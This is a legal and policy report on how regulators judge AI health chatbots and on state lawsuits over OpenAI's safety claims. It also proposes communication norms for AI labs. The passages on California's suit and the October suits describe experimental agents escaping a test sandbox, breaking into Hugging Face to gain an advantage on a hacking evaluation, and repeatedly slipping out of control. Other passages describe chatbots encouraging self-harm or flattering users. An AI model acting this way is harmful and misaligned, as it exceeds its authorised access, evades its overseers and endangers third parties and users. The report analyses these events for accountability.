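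The FDA had retreated from its view that estimating blood pressure is too risky for a wellness product, but it hadn't changed its view of disclaimers. The new guidance calls for a wellness product's promotional materials to be consistent with its stated use, and it includes an example of when a disclaimer can help. A company advertises a wearable to elite athletes, labels it for fitness only, and disclaims any use in diagnosis. The FDA accepts this as a wellness product because the audience, label and disclaimer are consistent. WHOOP's disclaimers, by contrast, contradicted its advertising and its gauge.

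This case would be harder to make against ChatGPT Health. A blood pressure reading has one obvious medical use, but a chatbot's answer can be about almost anything, so the FDA would have to identify a particular function. Emergency advice would be the best candidate. OpenAI's 99% figure for correctly sending people to emergency care is a claim about triage accuracy, which is much closer to WHOOP's "medical-grade" claim than to anything on the FDA's list of wellness claims.

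### What the FDA has done since

In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (FDA, 2026), a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. On its web page for the paper, the agency says that the paper isn't guidance, proposes no policy change, and doesn't address whether the FDA would need new legal powers to do what the paper discusses.

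Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises the approach on which the FDA is seeking comment. The FDA would judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. It regards software that directs a patient to seek emergency care as acting more independently than software that gives someone a risk score for future heart trouble. The FDA also asks whether software for patients is riskier because patients are less able to judge an answer, and raises concerns about conversations that start with general information and gradually become more directive. Scott Winters alleges a similar shift in his lawsuit against OpenAI.

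A developer that wants to avoid regulation might conclude from this that its chatbot should be vaguer in an emergency. A chatbot that says "You may want to talk to someone about this" looks less like a device than one that says "go to hospital now", but its advice is much worse. The FDA does recognise in its paper that sending too few people to hospital is dangerous, as is sending too many. It would be bad if companies had to choose between giving clear safety advice and staying unregulated.

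The comment period closed on 19 October. Patients, health care providers and device companies sent hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two measures of risk but asks the FDA not to use the word "device" for software outside the statutory definition (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Groups representing providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

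According to MedTech Dive, a trade publication, the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that uses generative AI. MedTech Dive also reports that commercial chatbots "don't currently fall under the FDA's purview". That fairly describes how the agency behaves, but its guidance does not exempt these chatbots.

The present approach can treat similar products very differently. Limbic, which offers cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone with an AI voice agent, takes part in an FDA pilot in which companies collect data on how patients fare. MedTech Dive mentions a study in which nearly a quarter of people who use large language models reported using one for their mental health. Their conversations may be quite similar to those Limbic's patients have, but Limbic has to deal with the FDA because it openly offers therapy. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient,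 a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not anyone markets them for health. This would remove the inconsistency, but the FDA would have to regulate products by how people use them instead of by their intended use, and a search engine might then also count as a medical device.

### Intended purpose in the European Union

European law uses the term "intended purpose". The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines it as the use for which a device is intended according to the manufacturer's label, instructions, "promotional or sales materials or statements", and clinical evaluation. The AI Act's similar definition for AI systems also includes promotional statements and adds the technical documentation.

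Both definitions depend on what the supplier has written or said. Neither mentions the supplier's knowledge of how customers behave or the circumstances of distribution, so a European regulator would have less evidence to use than the FDA if a company avoided medical claims in its publicity. But if an advertisement shows a chatbot interpreting a rash, the regulator can cite it as evidence of intended use. The device regulation also forbids manufacturers to suggest uses beyond those their device has passed assessment for, which is the closest European equivalent of the American rule on off-label promotion.

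Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions usually needs an assessment by an independent body before it goes on sale in the EU. Software that needs this assessment also counts as high-risk under the AI Act, which adds duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. If a clinic offers a general-purpose chatbot to patients as a diagnostic tool, the clinic can take on the provider's legal duties.

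Whether ChatGPT Health would count as a medical device in Europe today depends on the device regulation, which has applied since May 2021, and not on the AI Act. The AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Its rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices were originally due to start on 2 August 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in March 2026 the Council and the European Parliament both backed a new date of 2 August 2028. OpenAI left Europe out of the January launch without giving a reason in its post, and either privacy law or device law could explain the decision.

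### Comparing a drug with a model

No agency has a role like the FDA's for a chatbot's other uses, such as legal questions, tax returns and homework. Some people still suggest treating a developer's promotion of risky uses like off-label promotion. The table compares the two kinds of promotion under American law.

| | Prescription drug | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the label | The company drafts it, and the FDA must approve it | The developer writes a usage policy and can change it at any time |
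| Who tests each use | The company runs trials, and the FDA reviews them before the company may promote the use | The developer decides what to test and what to publish |
| Who stands between seller and user | A doctor, and usually a pharmacist | Nobody, for consumers. In business products, an employer or app maker may |
| What counts as promotion | Advertisements, sales visits, free samples, distributed articles, and other conduct that shows what the company intends | Advertisements and launch posts, and perhaps usage reports if a court treats them as commercial speech |
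| Who pays for harm | The company, through government settlements and patients' lawsuits, and sometimes the doctor | Largely unsettled. OpenAI's terms put the risk on the user, and lawsuits such as Winters's are testing that |

The drug company faces an outside check in every row. The developer faces one mainly after something has gone wrong.

### The usage policy as a label

A usage policy seems comparable to a drug label because it lists prohibited uses of the product. The version OpenAI published on 29 October 2025 forbids people to use its services to provide tailored advice in fields where advisers need a licence, such as law and medicine, unless a licensed professional has "appropriate involvement".

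Some readers thought this was a new restriction, and reports spread online that ChatGPT would stop answering medical questions. *OpenAI Restricts Use of ChatGPT for Medical Advice*, from the health care law firm Hooper Lundy, also presents it as a new prohibition and notes that it came days before seven lawsuits against the company. OpenAI said it had merged several policies into one set for all its products. Karan Singhal, who leads its health AI work, wrote on X that this was "not a new change to our terms" and that the model would behave as before.

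The earlier text supports Singhal. Since at least January 2025, OpenAI had barred people from providing tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional and disclosure that they were using AI. The new sentence drops the disclosure requirement and replaces "review" with the vaguer "appropriate involvement", so the rule became slightly looser while people were reporting that it had become stricter.

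OpenAI changed the text without needing anyone outside the company to agree that the new wording was as protective as the old. A drug company can't change its warnings that way.

The rule restricts users who provide advice to others, such as someone who builds a legal chatbot on OpenAI's models and sells it to tenants facing eviction. It doesn't restrict a woman who asks ChatGPT about her own rash, because she isn't advising anyone. It also doesn't restrict OpenAI, which isn't a user. The company could therefore launch ChatGPT Health ten weeks later without breaking its own policy, though many people who read the policy and the launch announcement would think they conflicted.

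A usage policy shouldn't set the legal limit on what a developer may advertise. If regulators punished developers for promoting uses that their own policies forbid, developers would remove those prohibitions. Users would lose useful warnings, and the promotion could continue. The policy can still serve as evidence. Suppose a hypothetical company, Larkfield, forbids people to use its chatbot for legal advice, then runs a commercial in which a tenant uses it to fight an eviction. The policy would help show that Larkfield knew of the risk, but it wouldn't count in the commercial's defense under the ordinary deception test.

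### Where the analogy breaks down

Off-label promotion is a problem because it lets a company avoid a legally required review. A developer that advertises help with tax returns isn't avoiding any review, since nobody approves software for giving tax advice. "Off-label" has no clear meaning for a product with no approved uses. The main argument for the drug rule, that a company will pay for trials if it can't advertise without them, also applies only where a regulator will review the trials. The FTC's substantiation rule is a weaker substitute because the seller is the first to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

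A model's purpose is also far more open-ended than a drug's. A company can test a painkiller for arthritis, menstrual pain and pain after surgery in three sets of trials, but it can't run a trial for every question people might ask a chatbot. The FDA concedes in its discussion paper that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test, and it proposes an assessment modelled on how doctors qualify. Developers would first test a device on benchmarks of medical knowledge, safety and communication. They would then confirm the results with clinical evidence, for example by running the software alongside real care without letting it affect patients. After launch, they would keep checking for declines in its performance.

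Professional licensing may be a better model than drug approval for general-purpose AI outside medicine too. States test lawyers' general competence rather than licensing them for each type of contract, expect them to turn down work they can't do, and discipline those who make serious mistakes. But the public can trust a licence partly because the profession can revoke it, and a developer that calls its model "PhD-level" based on exam results has not taken on the obligations that come with a licence.

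Chatbot users have no doctor standing between them and the product, which strengthens the case for strict rules. The law tolerates off-label prescribing largely because a doctor decides whether the drug suits the patient. When the FDA relaxed its policy in 2025 on what companies may say about unapproved uses, the change covered only communications to professionals. A parent who asks a chatbot about a feverish child at night has nobody to correct an overconfident advertisement. If regulators borrow anything from drug law for chatbots, the stricter treatment of promotion to the public is a good candidate.

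A regulator that applied the intended-use rule to chatbots would lack the financial penalties that made the rule effective against drug companies. Much of what those companies paid was under the False Claims Act, which prosecutors couldn't use in the same way against chatbot developers because public insurers don't pay for people's ChatGPT subscriptions.

An outright ban on promoting untested uses would fit poorly outside medicine and would probably be unconstitutional. Courts that protect a sales representative's truthful remarks about an unapproved use of a narcolepsy drug would be unlikely to let the government punish a truthful advertisement about help with homework. The drug rules' approach to evidence carries over much better. A regulator can look at a developer's advertising, product design and choice of audience together to work out what the developer is really offering, and can discount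 a disclaimer that contradicts them.

### Whether a published usage statistic shows intent

The FDA's 2021 rule that a company's knowledge of how its product is used doesn't alone prove an intended use seems not to protect OpenAI. The rule covers what health care providers do with a product already lawfully sold for some medical use, and most of the people in OpenAI's health statistics are ordinary members of the public. The FDA is therefore freer to weigh OpenAI's knowledge with other evidence, and Martin and Peile are right to count it, although it doesn't follow that knowledge alone proves intent.

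The principle behind the rule still makes sense for AI. A developer inevitably learns what people type into its chatbot, and it shouldn't be held responsible for every use it notices. If OpenAI had counted 40 million people a day asking about health and not published the figure, the count would be evidence that OpenAI knew about this use, but little evidence that OpenAI intended it.

When a company publishes a usage figure, it is making a statement, and the FDA treats a company's statements as evidence of what it intends. How strong that evidence is depends on the context. The academic paper that OpenAI's economists helped write about ChatGPT's users shows little more than that OpenAI knew how people were using it. In the launch post for ChatGPT Health, however, OpenAI gave its weekly usage figure and wrote that the new product "builds on this", presenting the existing use as its reason for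 making the product. Similarly, a drug company that noticed doctors prescribing its epilepsy drug for migraine and then sold it in a box marked "for migraine" couldn't defend itself by saying that it had merely known about the prescriptions.

Usage figures can also undermine a disclaimer, as they did in WHOOP's case. In a survey OpenAI published in its January report, 55% of people who had used AI for healthcare had used it to check or explore symptoms. A regulator could cite that figure to question whether the disclaimer "not intended for diagnosis" was having any effect.

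OpenAI could reply that a rule like this would punish it for being open, since a company that kept its figures secret would face less legal risk. The FDA avoids a similar problem with drugs by not counting a company's safety warnings about an off-label use as evidence that it intends that use. A developer that published how many people ask its chatbot about their symptoms and how often the answers were dangerously wrong would deserve the same treatment.

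## The state lawsuits over OpenAI's safety assurances

Between June and November 2026, the attorneys general of at least eleven states sued OpenAI under state law, all accusing it of misleading the public about safety. As of early December, no court seems to have ruled on whether any of the statements was deceptive. At the federal level, the FDA has left general-purpose chatbots alone, and the FTC has brought its cases about exaggerated AI claims against smaller companies.

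### From one lawsuit to eleven

Florida filed the first of these lawsuits on 1 June, when its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman personally in a state court in Highlands County. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, his office accused the company of marketing ChatGPT aggressively, including to children, while concealing serious risks. The state had already opened a criminal investigation after prosecutors read conversations between the chatbot and the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

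Eleven days later, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. The states want records on OpenAI's advertising, how it keeps users engaged, what it does with health data, how ChatGPT treats minors and older people, and sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of telling people what they want to hear (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). A subpoena is not an accusation, but it could produce the marketing department's account of what an advertisement was meant to make people believe. Under the FTC's 1983 statement, that kind of evidence settles much of the argument about implied claims.

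In July the dispute widened from what ChatGPT tells people to how OpenAI tests its models. Agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI explained that the models had inferred that Hugging Face might hold material that would help them on an evaluation of their hacking ability (quoted in City & State PA, 2026). In August the attorneys general of Iowa and fourteen other states wrote to Altman that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection law. They asked the company to stop the tests that led to the hack until it could show that it could run them responsibly (Iowa Attorney General's office, 2026). California opened a formal investigation the same month. It served its own subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General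 Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the eight states share counsel and that large passages of their complaints are identical. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (Platformer, 2026) reports that all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general and that the Canadian province of British Columbia had sued in September. Texas also sued OpenAI and Altman in October, and California sued OpenAI on 16 November.

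The states chose to file separate suits rather than one joint case. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) quotes Iowa's Brenna Bird, who said that separate suits let each attorney general use her own state's consumer fraud act, and Nebraska's Mike Hilgers, who wants Nebraska parents on the jury. Separate suits also make it hard for OpenAI to move all the cases to a single federal court, because each state relies on its own law. Florida expressly disclaims any federal claim. The drawback is that eleven judges may interpret the same advertisement differently.

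### What Florida says OpenAI advertised

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) gives the fullest account of OpenAI's marketing of any of the suits. It cites OpenAI's web page for parents and responds, "Not so." Several of its ten counts, such as negligence and collecting children's data without parental consent, barely depend on advertising. The count most relevant to this report alleges deceptive practices. Florida's test for deception is close to the FTC's, and state law directs courts to give great weight to FTC and federal court interpretations of the FTC Act. The concepts of net impression and implied claims therefore apply in the Highlands County case too.

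Florida lists OpenAI's statements without sorting them by type. Under the ordinary tests they divide roughly like this:

| What OpenAI published, as Florida describes it | Kind of claim | What Florida would need to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is "core to our mission" | Express, but probably puffery on its own | Some definite conduct that people would take the phrase to promise, and that OpenAI didn't deliver it |
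| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | Express safety assurance | What protection a teenager gets without changing any settings, and how often it fails |
| Posts that present the chatbot as a wholesome tool for children | Implied safety assurance | That parents took this message from the posts, and that it was false |
| "Generations of Farming", a campaign in which ChatGPT helps to run a 2,000-acre farm | Implied fitness claim | That viewers think its crop diagnoses are reliable, and that they aren't |
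| Advertisements about a family tamale business, with help on pricing, broken machinery and staff problems | Implied fitness claim | The same, task by task |
| Posts that encourage people to trust ChatGPT in managing their healthcare | Implied fitness claim about health | Which decisions people thought they could leave to it, and its error rate on those |
| An agent that "notably surpasses human performance" on data science tasks | Express | That OpenAI had no sound test, or that the test didn't resemble real work |
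| "Deep research" that gives cited results, "useful for" literature reviews | Express fitness claim | How often the citations are wrong or invented |
| Advertisements that don't mention errors | Omission | That the advertisements made people expect something that the missing fact would have corrected |

A few of the phrases add little. "Effortlessly" planning a trip is puffery, and Altman's "Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" has the same problem as his other remarks at the GPT-5 launch.

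### Safe by default

The line about teenagers is probably the best one for Florida's case. "Helps" softens it, but "by default" is a statement of fact, since it implies that a teenager who changes no settings is protected. Florida alleges that the free version of ChatGPT doesn't check ages, and that parents get alerts only if the family has linked its accounts, and then only in "limited situations". If that is right, the default protection is weaker than a parent would expect. OpenAI can respond that it began using people's behaviour in January 2026 to estimate which accounts belong to minors, so a court would have to look at how well the estimate works.

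Florida's evidence of danger is grim, but it doesn't bear very directly on this statement. The state cites the death of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old whose parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. It also cites a study in which researchers posing as teenagers typically got a brief warning followed by detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. Both date from before OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. In another study, chatbots went along 90% of the time with a depressed teenager's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month, but that figure pools several companies' products. To prove the assurance false, Florida would need tests of teenagers' accounts on ChatGPT as it was when OpenAI made the assurance.

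### The farm and the tamales

As Florida describes it, the farming campaign shows ChatGPT recording harvests, drawing seed maps, keeping the books and diagnosing crop problems. Nobody in it says that ChatGPT is reliable, so viewers draw their own conclusions. A judge might find the implied claim clear enough without a survey, as the FTC did with Kraft. If the family in the advertisement are real customers, the FTC's rules on testimonials would also suggest that viewers take their results as typical.

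The claim is hard to prove false because none of the errors that Florida describes involves farming. The state points to bad tax advice, lawyers whom courts fined for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and an international study in which AI assistants answered news questions badly about 45% of the time. That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it covers several assistants and counts answers with any significant problem, most often poor sourcing. About a fifth of the answers had major errors of accuracy, which is still a lot.

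Florida tries to get around this by alleging a much broader implied claim, that ChatGPT is reliable for "almost any of life's daily affairs". Any serious error then counts as evidence against that claim. But the broader the claim, the harder it is to show that viewers inferred it from a film about a farm. Sayyed made the same complaint about the FTC's July proposal, which combined many slogans into one promise. Florida would do better to choose three or four advertised tasks, test ChatGPT on them, and run a copy test on only the advertisements that show those tasks.

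Health is the best candidate for that, because the FTC presumes that implied health claims are material and there is direct evidence about how ordinary people fare when they use chatbots. Florida cites the study by Bean and colleagues but slightly misreports it, blaming the AI itself for misdiagnoses that arose when people used it. The age of the tested models matters more than this error, which hardly affects an advertising case because an advertisement that invites the public to rely on a chatbot is a claim about what happens when people use it.

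### The missing warnings

Florida alleges that the advertisements don't disclose that ChatGPT can make mistakes or invent information. This is the most natural complaint about the advertisements, but it is one of the weaker ones when stated so generally. Sellers don't have to disclose everything useful, and OpenAI can say that everybody knows chatbots make mistakes and that it tells users so in the product.

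The complaint is stronger where the state names a danger that people don't expect. Florida alleges that OpenAI never warned that ChatGPT might suggest self-harm or violence unprompted, or that teenagers might become dependent on it. The disclaimer "ChatGPT can make mistakes" doesn't cover those dangers, because a parent who reads it will think of errors like a wrong date in a history essay. The state also alleges cognitive decline, but on thinner evidence, mainly a small laboratory experiment on essay writing that can't establish a lasting loss of ability.

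### Safety testing, and a chatbot that says "I"

Two of the alleged deceptions don't depend on conventional advertisements. In one, Florida says OpenAI falsely represented that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. To support this, the state alleges that in 2024 OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day and cut months of testing to one week, and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted longer. It also quotes an employee who complained that the company had arranged the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe.

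Deception also requires a representation, though, and in the marketing section of its complaint Florida does not quote anyone at OpenAI promising adequate tests. It cites the company's Preparedness Framework, a published plan for testing dangerous models, which according to the complaint called for extensive evaluation of high-risk systems, but OpenAI had rated GPT-4o "medium". The state may find a clearer promise in a system card or an interview, and the subpoena may help.

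The complaint's long chapter on Altman's character includes a promise that is easier to check. OpenAI announced that it would give 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control future AI. Florida alleges that the team got 1% to 2%, mostly on the oldest machines. Because the promise gave a percentage, it can't be puffery. OpenAI could reply that the figure covered a four-year period, and could reasonably question whether anybody subscribed to ChatGPT because of the promise.

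Florida also argues that ChatGPT falsely represents itself as having human characteristics by saying "I" and using emotional language. It cites an experiment in which participants judged GPT-4.5 to be human more often than they did the actual human. But the researchers had instructed the model to play a human character, and participants didn't know which of their two partners was the machine, whereas people who open ChatGPT know they are talking to one. The argument seems more promising in a narrower form, because months of warm replies may well lead a lonely user to believe that ChatGPT cares about them. Researchers could measure that belief, though they would have to survey users instead of viewers of an advertisement.

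### The eight October suits and Texas

The eight October complaints make many of the same claims. The Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) summarises their shared theory that the harms were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT gets adequate safety testing while the company undermined safety for profit. Florida pleads that theory in nearly the same words. The eight states can add the Hugging Face attack, which happened after Florida filed.

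The states emphasize different things. *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* presents Arizona's case as one about deception over ChatGPT's safety. Arizona also alleges that the chatbot encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling parents or friends. Iowa, in Opsahl's account, stresses missing warnings and restrictions, which is a theory of deception by omission. Bird is blunter in public, saying that OpenAI "claims ChatGPT is safe" while it gives dangerous medical advice. The safety claim would be express if OpenAI had made it in those words, but the company statements Florida quotes are more carefully worded. Idaho writes of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", which no consumer statute was designed to address.

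Texas accuses OpenAI and Altman of releasing a chatbot that often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. When the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, settled with Pieces Technologies, he had only one number to dispute. In this case Texas, like the other states suing OpenAI, has to prove what a large and varied body of publicity meant.

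The states have a recent model in their case against Meta, which agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement of nearly every state's claims over teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram. Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the accusations against OpenAI resemble those against Meta. Settlement is therefore a likely outcome for the OpenAI cases too, and it would leave the legal questions about implied claims unanswered.

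### California and the sandbox

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns a different kind of safety assurance, about experimental models that the public can't use. According to the state, OpenAI assured people that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, monitored its models robustly, and tested them in sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to stop a model from reaching the outside world.

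California alleges that these statements misled both customers and the public. It says OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while it experiments, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack that agents had escaped. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it didn't know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it. California also says OpenAI has admitted to the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also accuses the company of stonewalling the investigation.

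If OpenAI's words were close to the state's paraphrase, these are express claims and California needs no copy test. "Constant oversight" is either true or false, but "robust monitoring" is more open to argument, so much depends on the exact wording. The 80 incidents also need explaining, because a loss of control could mean anything from a serious break-in to an agent opening a web page it shouldn't have. OpenAI has said that it found nothing close to the July attack among the other cases it is reviewing.

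It is also fair to ask whom the statements misled. Hugging Face didn't lower its defences because of a blog post, and a subscriber who wants recipes may not care how OpenAI tests unreleased models. But regulators have long treated false assurances about things customers can't see as deceptive. In 2020, for example, the FTC accused Zoom of overstating how well it encrypted video calls. California's own precedent is *Kasky v. Nike*, which concerned statements about factories, not shoes. The attorney general must show that the public is likely to be deceived, but doesn't have to produce someone who relied on the statement.

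California also brings a claim for public nuisance, meaning harm to a whole community. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability for companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing the danger. It rejected their free speech argument because such promotion implied that the paint was safe there, which made it an implied fitness claim. The ruling would help Florida, which also pleads nuisance, more than California, whose complaint is about an attack on computers.

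In its public announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's office complains that the public has to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. This argument is more about unfairness than deception, so California may win on it even if nobody believed what OpenAI wrote about sandboxes.

### OpenAI's public answers

OpenAI has mostly responded by describing improvements. After the October suits, it said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wanted policies for the entire AI industry, "not just one company". In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger guardrails and parental controls. The Associated Press notes that all the allegations in the eight suits may predate that version. Common Sense Media, which reviews products for children, reported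 in October that some of the new protections don't work as intended. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded to California by saying it had improved safety since the summer.

Later improvements don't make earlier statements true, but they make it harder for a state to argue that it needs an injunction, and a judge may take them into account when setting a penalty. "Industry-leading" is also a new safety claim, made to reporters by the company that sells the product, so after *Kasky*, OpenAI should be ready to prove it in California.

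### The likely defences

OpenAI's lawyers will probably begin by arguing that its statements were puffery. That defense should defeat a claim based on the mission statement alone, because no experiment could show that safety isn't core to someone's mission. It is much weaker against "by default", the data science comparison or a promise of constant oversight. Even vague assurances can create legal risk when they concern the thing that went wrong. After an explosion killed 29 miners in West Virginia in 2010, a federal judge there let investors sue the mine's owner, Massey Energy, over its statements about safety, although the company argued that they were too general to support a claim. The comparison is imperfect because investors study such statements more closely than teenagers do.

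The second defence is that OpenAI warned people. This has some force against a general claim that ChatGPT is unreliable, as it did when Mark Walters sued over an accusation that ChatGPT had invented, but little against a claim about a specific danger that no warning mentioned. Warnings can also become evidence against the company that gives them. To prove that OpenAI knew of the danger, Florida quotes the 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which OpenAI conceded that the model might give "advice on committing crimes". California likewise cites OpenAI's years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks. OpenAI can fairly answer that it can't have hidden a risk it published. The reply is that parents don't read technical reports, and that the advertisements they saw left out the risk.

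Florida must prove reliance and causation for only some of its counts. To win civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, it has to show that a practice was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and that OpenAI knew or should have known this. For fraud, it must prove that people relied on the assurance about teenagers and were harmed as a result, which it has so far asserted without naming any Floridian who read the post. The damages claims are even harder to connect to the marketing, because the students shot by the Florida State gunman hadn't chosen ChatGPT. The marketing counts are easier to prove, but the deaths that make the complaint so powerful relate mainly to the harder counts.

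The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, so it is a weak defence for advertisements. It is a stronger defence for what the chatbot says, because a court would more strictly examine an order that regulated the content of conversations, such as one that forbade ChatGPT to say "I" or to agree with people too readily. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a mother's suit against Character.AI over her son's suicide, declined at an early stage to hold that it is.

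Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what others post on them, looks like OpenAI's weakest defense. The law covers information provided by someone else, but OpenAI wrote its own advertisements and its model composes ChatGPT's answers. The company might have an argument when ChatGPT only passes on a web page. Two of the law's original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that it doesn't protect generative AI. Even where Section 230 does apply, it may not cover a company's own promises. In 2024 a federal appeals court in California let families sue the maker of an anonymous messaging app that had promised to unmask bullies and allegedly never did, but it rejected their claims that the app was defective. On that reasoning, the claim that OpenAI broke its safety assurances is the part of a state's case most likely to survive.

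### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California also has a law specific to AI developers, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It forbids a frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead people about whether it follows that framework.

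The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from its developer's control. Nearly everything in Florida's complaint falls outside this definition. False statements about teenagers' safety or medical advice fall under ordinary consumer law. OpenAI's assurances about sandboxes and monitoring fit much better, even though the Hugging Face attack was not a catastrophe, because the rule covers what a company says about managing the risk.

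SB 53 excuses a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances, an exception that ordinary deception law lacks. Under SB 53, California would therefore have to address OpenAI's state of mind, and its allegation that the company "ignored or missed" the warning signs leaves that open. OpenAI could hardly call its later assurances honest if it had ignored the signs, but if it missed them, it might have been honest, and the dispute would then be over whether a careful company would have noticed.

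Only the attorney general can enforce the penalties, which depend on how serious the violation is and can't exceed $1 million per violation. The penalty section covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that misleads people breaks the law but faces no fine under it. A million dollars is trivial for OpenAI. California's general unfair competition law allows only $2,500 per violation, but a court may count violations by the number of people affected, so the total for a product as popular as ChatGPT could be far higher.

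That may be one reason the caption of California's November complaint names the unfair competition law and the nuisance statute but not SB 53. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the unfair competition law lets it sue over business practices that break other statutes. Outside the courts, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied the violation and argued that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. No court appears to have imposed a penalty under SB 53 so far.

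New York's equivalent is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 barred large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or about the safety documents it required. The knowledge requirement made violations harder to prove than under California's rule, though the bill expressly covered omissions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to SB 53. The amended version apparently includes a rule on misleading statements modelled on California's, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so New York's attorney general will have to rely on the state's ordinary consumer protection law for anything OpenAI said in 2026.

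## Whether AI labs should adopt stricter communications norms

The states' cases against OpenAI may take years or end in settlements, but labs needn't wait for a judgment to adopt rules about what they publish. The problems that usage statistics, benchmark scores and disclaimers have caused suggest four rules.

### Four candidate norms

1. Before a company publishes anything that promotes a product, it writes down each factual message about safety or fitness that a significant minority of the intended audience would reasonably take from it. It publishes only if it already holds evidence for every message on the list, of a kind that experts in the field would accept. If staff disagree about what people will understand, they run a copy test.
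2. In promotional material, a company says how many people use its product for a sensitive purpose only if it also gives, beside the number, the measured rate of serious errors for that purpose. Sensitive purposes are health, law, personal finance and emotional crisis, as well as anything aimed at children. The company states which model it tested, when and how.
3. A company doesn't promote a use that its own usage policy forbids. If the policy allows the use on conditions, such as review by a professional, the promotion shows people meeting those conditions.
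4. A company keeps research reports separate from sales. A report explains its methods, includes unfavourable findings and discloses who paid for it. It contains no customer stories and no invitation to sign up. Marketing staff may quote it later, but the first two norms then apply to what they write.

The first norm mostly restates existing law, but the written list of implied claims is new. A company that has made one can't plausibly say later that it never thought of a claim on the list. Its lawyers may therefore dislike the idea, since investigators could ask for the list.

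The second norm goes well beyond the law, which doesn't require a company to add an error rate to a true usage figure unless the figure misleads without it. The fourth borrows from the FDA's conditions for scientific exchange about unapproved uses of drugs. Those conditions assume an audience of doctors, but anyone can read a usage report, so the ban on success stories matters more there.

### Two rewritten examples

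The wording and figures in these examples are invented, like Larkfield itself. Suppose Larkfield's home page carries this line:

> Every day, 3 million people turn to Larkfield with questions about their health.

Under the norms it might become:

> About 3 million people a day ask Larkfield about their health. In March, 2,000 volunteers acted out medical cases using Larkfield 5. Of those acting out an emergency, 4 in 100 decided they could wait. We haven't tested it with people who were really ill.

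Replacing "turn to" with "ask" makes Larkfield's wording a little less warm. Providing the error rate requires a trial, which the company would have to repeat for each major release.

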